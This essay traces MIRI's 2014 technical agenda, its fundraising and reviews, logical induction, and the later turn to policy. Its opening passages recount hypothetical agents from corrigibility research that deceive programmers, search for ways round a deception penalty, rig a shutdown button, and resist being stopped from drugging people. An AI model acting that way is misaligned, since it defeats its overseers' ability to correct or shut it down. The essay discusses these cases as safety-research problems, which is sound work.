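Another idea is to keep the ordinary goal and add penalties for actions such as deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues thought this generally wouldn't work because the original incentive would remain. If the agent's goal differs from the one the programmers intended, it benefits when they wrongly believe the goals match, so it has a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. A larger penalty wouldn't deter those methods. The designers would have built a system that searches for ways to defeat them, and would be relying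 on the search to fail. Soares and colleagues compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

They found a variation on a technique by Stuart Armstrong of FHI more promising. This variation keeps adjusting the reward for shutdown so that the agent always expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the button. If the agent wins a lottery and can now achieve more by continuing to run, its reward for shutdown rises to match. The agent no longer has an incentive to change the chance of a press, but it has other bad incentives.

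Suppose the agent's normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails. If the agent only watches the toss, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10. The adjustment raises the pressed case to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. It also has no reason to spend effort making its other machines obey the button, because the adjustment compensates it for whatever it loses when they don't. Soares and colleagues had no solution that met all five conditions.

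### Value learning

Nobody can write down everything people care about, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted systems to learn it from examples, much as software learns to recognise cats in pictures. They imagined training examples that label scenes of happy people as good and scenes of needless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits these examples might count anything human-shaped that looks happy as good, and the system might then fill the world with cheerful animatronic figures. One problem is how to make a system identify distinctions that its examples leave open and ask its operators about them.

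A more intelligent system might understand what its makers meant and still not act on it. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Learning goals from people doesn't remove the need for corrigibility. In an example from Soares and colleagues, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect their own complaints to keep it in check. The agent learns which drugs produce the most satisfaction, and resists when the programmers try to stop it from drugging people.

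### The case for these topics

Soares and Fallenstein expected early smarter-than-human systems to do much of the later research, so they concentrated on work that people could not safely leave to those systems. Corrigibility is the clearest case, since nobody should rely on a system that has reasons to deceive its operators to design a system that has no such reasons. By contrast, an intelligent agent would improve its own computer vision anyway, because seeing better helps with almost any goal.

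Soares and Fallenstein used another blackmail case to argue that an AI may not fix a flaw in its decision theory the way it would improve its vision, even though agents benefit from making better decisions. A blackmailer has the AI's original code and can release a virus that will cost the AI $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The virus would hurt the blackmailer too, so he releases it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. An AI that would certainly refuse is therefore safe. But a causal reasoner won't take the chance to rewrite itself to refuse, because the rewrite can't change the blackmailer's prediction, which is based on the original code, and paying is cheaper than refusing if the virus does arrive.

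The argument is weaker for logical uncertainty. Better probabilities for unsolved problems would help with almost any goal, so an agent should want to improve them, just as it would want to improve its vision. Soares and Fallenstein could still argue more generally that delegating a task is risky if people do not understand what the task is. They thought it would be hard to tell a machine to "find good ways to update probabilities" before anyone understood Bayesian reasoning. This is a good reason to work out what the problem is, but a machine might still be able to do most of the work of solving it.

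MIRI's researchers also wanted topics that were tractable and uncrowded. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because many researchers were already studying it. No designs for smarter-than-human systems existed yet, so the tractable work was mostly theory. In *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, Soares (2015) gave two precedents for such early work. Butler Lampson built simple models of covert channels, which are hidden ways of passing information out of a computer system, two decades before anyone observed one in the wild. Researchers also studied quantum algorithms long before anyone had a large quantum computer. These examples show that early theory can prove useful, but not how often, since Soares did not count the cases where it didn't.

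Soares and Fallenstein also tried to choose work that would help with alignment in particular. They admitted that progress on the agenda could make intelligent systems easier to design in general, which is in tension with that aim. They expected it to help much more with aligned systems, because people could build a capable system without the theory but would struggle to justify trusting it.

Soares and Fallenstein's main argument for putting theory first came from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to trace every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and then work backwards to find the best move. No computer can search every sequence, but chess programmers could use the idea to design programs that search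 some of them. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that practice has often come before theory in other fields, but they thought the order mattered more in theirs because a mistake could be catastrophic.

Karnofsky had warned in 2012 that theory written this early might turn out to be irrelevant. Soares and Fallenstein replied that any work done in advance carries this risk, and that it was wiser to start now than to try to produce all the theory at the last minute. They did not estimate the size of the risk, though an estimate would have mattered to a donor choosing between MIRI and another charity.

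### The debate on LessWrong

Soares answered questions about the agenda on LessWrong when it came out. One commenter doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and thought safety and capability had to develop together. The commenter had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares agreed that a prototype of a generally intelligent system would be very useful, but nobody had one, and he thought it would be imprudent to neglect safety until somebody did. Meanwhile, theorists could work out what an ideal system would do with unlimited computing power, as Shannon had for chess. This is a good answer to anyone who wanted to wait, but it leaves open whether theory was a better use of money than experiments on the AI systems of the time.

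Another objection was that bridges and aircraft were better comparisons than chess. Engineers knew the basic physics, but they needed experiments as well as theory to work out the complications of materials and airflow. Soares agreed that experiments were necessary, both to find the right theoretical questions and to deal with complications afterwards. He wanted to start with theory because he thought existing systems were too far from general AI for practical work on them to be likely to matter later. He also expected general AI to require more than deeper neural networks. AI companies have since built very capable general systems largely by training much bigger neural networks, without first answering the agenda's questions, so Soares was probably too pessimistic about practical work.

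The longest exchange was about whether intelligence has an ideal form. Mark Friedenbach saw no evidence that it does. In his view, the human brain is a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, together with ways of learning new ones, and AI designers could succeed with something similar. Soares asked what the heuristics were supposed to achieve. He argued that unlimited computing power can only make a problem easier, so anyone who knows how to build a practical intelligent system should also be able to describe one with unlimited computing power. He had not seen a description that would work reliably.

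This reply shows a gap in people's understanding, but they might not have to fill it to build an intelligent system, since evolution produced the brain without understanding anything. Soares largely accepted this later in the discussion, saying that people could probably reach general intelligence by adding more and more parts. But he thought the result would be very hard to align, because it would end up with a jumble of desires, as humans did, but a different one from ours. So Friedenbach had a strong case that developers could build capable AI without the theory, but the success of heuristics does not settle whether they could also make it safe that way.

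Friedenbach also suggested that a humanlike intelligence is general because its behaviour keeps drifting, so one with permanently fixed goals might be a contradiction in terms. Soares thought they were using different notions of reliability and left the conversation without resolving this. If Friedenbach was right, MIRI may have been looking for something that cannot exist in a humanlike system, but systems whose goals drift would still be dangerous.

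The chess analogy could not settle the argument about ideals. Chess has fixed rules and a definition of winning, so perfect play exists whether or not anyone has described it. Friedenbach doubted that intelligence has any equivalent. The same dispute came up in comments on *Embedded World-Models*, a later MIRI essay. One commenter argued that a strong chess player may make the same moves as someone who consults every possible player and weighs their advice, but is not following that rule even approximately. Another replied that this was like saying we need aeroplanes but not fluid dynamics. *Embedded World-Models* makes the more modest claim that the answers "don't need to run" on a computer because the aim is to understand some phenomena. Such theory can be worthwhile even if no real system approximates an ideal, but researchers would then need to argue separately that it will help anyone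 build a safe system.

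## What MIRI promised donors and what it delivered

When MIRI opened the winter drive, it told donors that since launching its summer drive it had finished two papers, including the one on corrigibility, and a technical report on decision theory. It had also published four short analyses, five interviews with experts and the reading guide to its research. It was sponsoring 13 MIRIx groups in five countries and had run 12 weeks of online discussion of Bostrom's book. Soares had given a talk on decision theory at Purdue University, and MIRI had taken part in a conference for effective altruists.

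Donors could check most of these claims, but they could learn little about the quality of the research from a count of papers and talks. Muehlhauser expected many of them to ask whether MIRI was a better use of their money than other charities. He called detailed comparisons "beyond the scope of this announcement" in a footnote to MIRI's appeal and offered to discuss them by phone.

### The eight planned uses of the money

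MIRI listed eight things that donations would support. It gave no costs and few dates.

| Planned use | What happened |
|---|---|
| Finish several papers and reports, including the agenda | The agenda came out on 23 December 2014, and some of its supporting papers in early 2015 |
| Launch a forum for technical research | The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum opened in the first half of 2015 |
| Expand MIRIx | MIRIx had 14 groups by March 2015, one more than in December |
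| Plan research workshops, including one on decision theory at Cambridge in May 2015 | In March 2015 MIRI was still preparing the Cambridge event and a series of summer workshops |
| Host visiting researchers, including Patrick LaVictoire and Matt Elder in January | LaVictoire joined the staff in March 2015 |
| Finish several strategic analyses | Two large pieces were still unfinished in March 2015 |
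| Finish editing the book of Yudkowsky's Sequences | The ebook came out in March 2015; MIRI had planned it for 2014 |
| Help fund SPARC, a camp for mathematically talented teenagers | In March 2015 MIRI was sponsoring that summer's camp |

The agenda, the forum and the book were specific products, and MIRI delivered all three within months. Jesse Galef's newsletter announcing the forum linked to three digests of the work researchers had posted there before the launch. Most of the other items were continuing activities with no target. A promise to "continue to host visiting researchers" was hard to break, so the list did little to answer Karnofsky's 2012 complaint that MIRI lacked clear measures by which it could fail.

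Hosting visitors probably did the most for MIRI's research. Besides LaVictoire, two of the eight visitors MIRI named for 2014, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, later became full-time researchers there. The winter drive did not pay for those earlier visits, but they suggest hosting visitors was a good way to find staff. SPARC had a weaker connection to the research. It taught nothing about MIRI's work, but by March 2015 at least one former student had shown serious interest in a job at MIRI.

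The money from the winter drive went into MIRI's general funds, so nobody can trace it to particular items. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, and at that rate the drive's $200,000 would cover about six weeks. Some of the work would have happened anyway. The agenda, for example, came out so soon after the drive that the new money can't have paid for much of it.

### Muehlhauser's verdict on 2014

In MIRI's March 2015 review, Muehlhauser described the field as much larger and healthier than a year earlier. MIRI had four full-time technical researchers, up from one, although the fourth, LaVictoire, had only just joined. About 85 people had attended at least one MIRIx workshop, and around 25 promising researchers had confirmed they could come to an introductory workshop that summer.

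MIRI counted 14 technical papers or reports for 2014, including the agenda and a series of blog posts. It had counted ten for 2013, seven of them unusually short. It held only one research workshop in 2014, so that its researchers could write up existing results and Muehlhauser could concentrate on recruiting.

Muehlhauser still judged that the research programme had grown less than he had planned, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruiting efforts. MIRI had also missed its fundraising goal, which suggests the June plan was too ambitious for an organisation of its size. By the time of the review, it had hired contractors to look after MIRIx and organise the summer workshops.

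### A new director and a research grant

Muehlhauser had been reluctant to give up a research position when the board asked him to run the institute in 2011, and the job at GiveWell took him back to research. In the *June 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015), he told supporters that the board had unanimously backed Soares to succeed him. MIRI's reasons included Soares's technical ability, clear communication and strategic thinking. The choice left MIRI with less research time, since Soares had been one of its few full-time researchers and his new job was mainly administrative.

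On 1 July 2015 MIRI announced a grant of $299,310 from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had given $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Of MIRI's share, $250,000 was for workshops and a few person-years of research on the agenda's open problems, spread over three years. The other $49,310 was for AI Impacts, a project that studied the likely effects of advanced AI.

MIRI's researchers were also to collaborate on two projects funded by grants to other people. Owain Evans at FHI received $227,212 to develop ways for software to learn what people want even though people often act irrationally. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge received $36,750 to work with Fallenstein on a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs) that could reason about itself.

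In June 2014 Muehlhauser had thought grants would need a couple of years of preparation, so this money came sooner than he expected. The agenda probably helped by giving an outside funder a defined set of problems to pay for.

### A second agenda and logical induction

In 2016 MIRI published another research agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. MIRI planned to split its research time about equally between this agenda and the 2014 one. According to MIRI's *New paper*, the new work would help more if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and grew directly out of existing machine learning. The new agenda moved MIRI some way towards the critics who had wanted research closer to real systems.

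One of its eight topics was how a system can notice that its training examples leave a question open. For example, a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has never learned whether cats are food could stop and ask a person. With conservative concepts, another topic, the robot would assume that unusual cases are not food, since leaving out an ingredient does less harm than cooking the cat. A third, mild optimisation, was about systems that stop once they have achieved a goal well enough, instead of using more and more resources to do slightly better.

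The 2014 agenda's main result was the September 2016 paper "Logical Induction". In MIRI's autumn appeal, Soares described it as a way to give reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures faster than anyone can prove or refute them. Finding a way to assign such probabilities was one of the problems the agenda had left open.

The method treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Simple computer programs trade these shares while a theorem prover slowly proves or disproves more statements. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

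For example, suppose a share pays $1 if a particular digit of pi is a 7. If such shares kept selling for 30 cents, a program could make money by selling them, because only about one digit in ten is a 7. So unless some efficient program can find a pattern in the digits, the prices must settle near 10 cents, and they can do so long before anyone has calculated the digits. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use, but it gave researchers a precise account of what good reasoning about unproved statements could look like.

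Soares had also set MIRI a goal for 2020, which was to develop a version of AIXI that was part of its world. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. It extends Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that acts, but like the predictor, it sits outside its world. Soares called the goal very ambitious and logical induction a promising step toward it. MIRI did not report reaching the goal in its December 2020 update.

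### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy was a grantmaking project run by staff from GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, with Karnofsky as executive director. It assessed MIRI's research in 2016. For the review, MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months, roughly the period since the winter drive. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and one with systems that reason about themselves.

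Open Philanthropy's technical advisers Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah, Steinhardt and Amodei reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers assigned to each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI presented the fifth result, an early version of logical induction, in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

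The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. They rated a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar on their theorem prover more highly, and one reviewer said relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda was less likely to reduce AI risks than other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

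The comparison with a student was somewhat unfair. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly because Christiano had collaborated with MIRI on older papers, so the sample left out some of MIRI's earlier results. Two of the advisers, Steinhardt and Amodei, had also argued with MIRI in 2013 about its approach. But most of the outside academics were unimpressed too, so that disagreement probably doesn't explain the low opinion of the papers.

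The judgement that the agenda was unlikely to help with safety is less secure. Open Philanthropy had the outside academics assess MIRI's progress and its own staff and advisers assess the agenda's relevance. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against the research, and donors could not expect to learn from a quick outside review whether MIRI was succeeding.

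Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but settled on $500,000 for one year. It made the grant partly because it thought its own assessment might be wrong and that MIRI would draw more people into a neglected field. It also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and for the time its staff had spent on the review. The grant was more than twice what the winter drive had raised, but much of the case for it was not based on the research.

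Soares replied in a post by MIRI (2016) that the criticisms were generally reasonable, but he was more confident than the reviewers because two of the papers they disliked had led directly to logical induction. He accepted that MIRI might have explained the papers badly.

Logical induction partly changed Open Philanthropy's mind. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* reports a very positive review of the work by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation, and recommends $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of most of the technical advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. A commenter on MIRI's autumn 2016 appeal lost a $1,000 even-odds bet that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable.

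### Why MIRI stopped putting research first

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to new research that it kept largely private. Soares said the research aimed to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the methods that train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", because he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Progress had also been too slow given how soon he thought general AI might arrive.

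Soares was writing about the research begun in 2017, not the 2014 agenda. MIRI was still publishing work in the 2014 agenda's tradition in 2020. That year, for instance, Garrabrant developed a mathematical framework for agents that does not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. But the agenda was no longer MIRI's main focus, and MIRI did not try to enlarge the team working on it in 2021 or 2022.

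By 2020, donors like those of 2014 supplied a much smaller share of MIRI's income. That year Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, gave about $900,000. Everyone else gave about $1.1 million, or 17% of the total.

Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in October 2023, set out a new strategy in a post by MIRI (2024). MIRI would now work mainly on policy and communications, hoping for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It would continue alignment research as a lower priority.

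Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some MIRI staff had expected. It also had more hope of influencing governments, because policymakers and the public had responded better than expected to warnings about extinction. Bourgon still thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse. The new strategy nearly reversed MIRI's 2013 decision to give up most outreach for research.

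Lisa, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote. She wrote that MIRI's greater long-term advantage was in research, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would do more good than appeals to the public. Someone commenting on the strategy objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. The commenter added that ideas in science often arrive suddenly, as Einstein's did.

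The objection is a good reason for more people to try new approaches, but a weaker reason for MIRI to keep funding its own. Its leaders had already spent years looking for an approach they believed in, and they expected to run out of time. Comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter suggest that Garrabrant, Demski and others working on agent foundations, MIRI's name by then for the subject of the 2014 agenda, were leaving.

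### MIRI's work and fundraising since 2025

In December 2024, MIRI told supporters that it had not held a fundraiser that year because it had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024). In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", a bestselling book arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. MIRI then opened its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million.

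In 2025, MIRI gave donors far more financial information than it had in 2014. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and to need about $8 million in 2026, of which it planned to spend $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research (MIRI, 2025). By then its research was mostly on governance, and it supported only "a small amount" of alignment research. MIRI said that $6 million would bring its reserves up to two years of spending, but it was less specific about results. A commenter on the appeal asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over similar organisations, much the same question that Muehlhauser had offered to discuss by phone.

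The Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the first $1.6 million, and MIRI said it would receive this grant only to the extent that donors matched it. By Christmas Eve, donors had given about $515,000, less than a third of the amount needed for the full match. In January, MIRI first counted just over $1.6 million in gifts, but later accounting raised the total to $1.8 million. A gift in late December 2025 was therefore much more likely to bring in matching money than a gift to the winter drive, which filled up weeks early.

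The 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, 57% of its target but more than any earlier MIRI fundraiser. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) thanks about 350 donors, including Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall, who had helped fund the summer 2014 match. MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The fundraiser and these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

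In MIRI's recent research, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. By autumn 2026 MIRI was also publishing news analysis and a memo on China's willingness to negotiate over AI.

In November 2026 MIRI launched a public campaign about the risk of extinction, with a film it planned to show in cinemas. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, welcomed the investment but doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject, because it does not define superintelligence or explain why that would threaten people.
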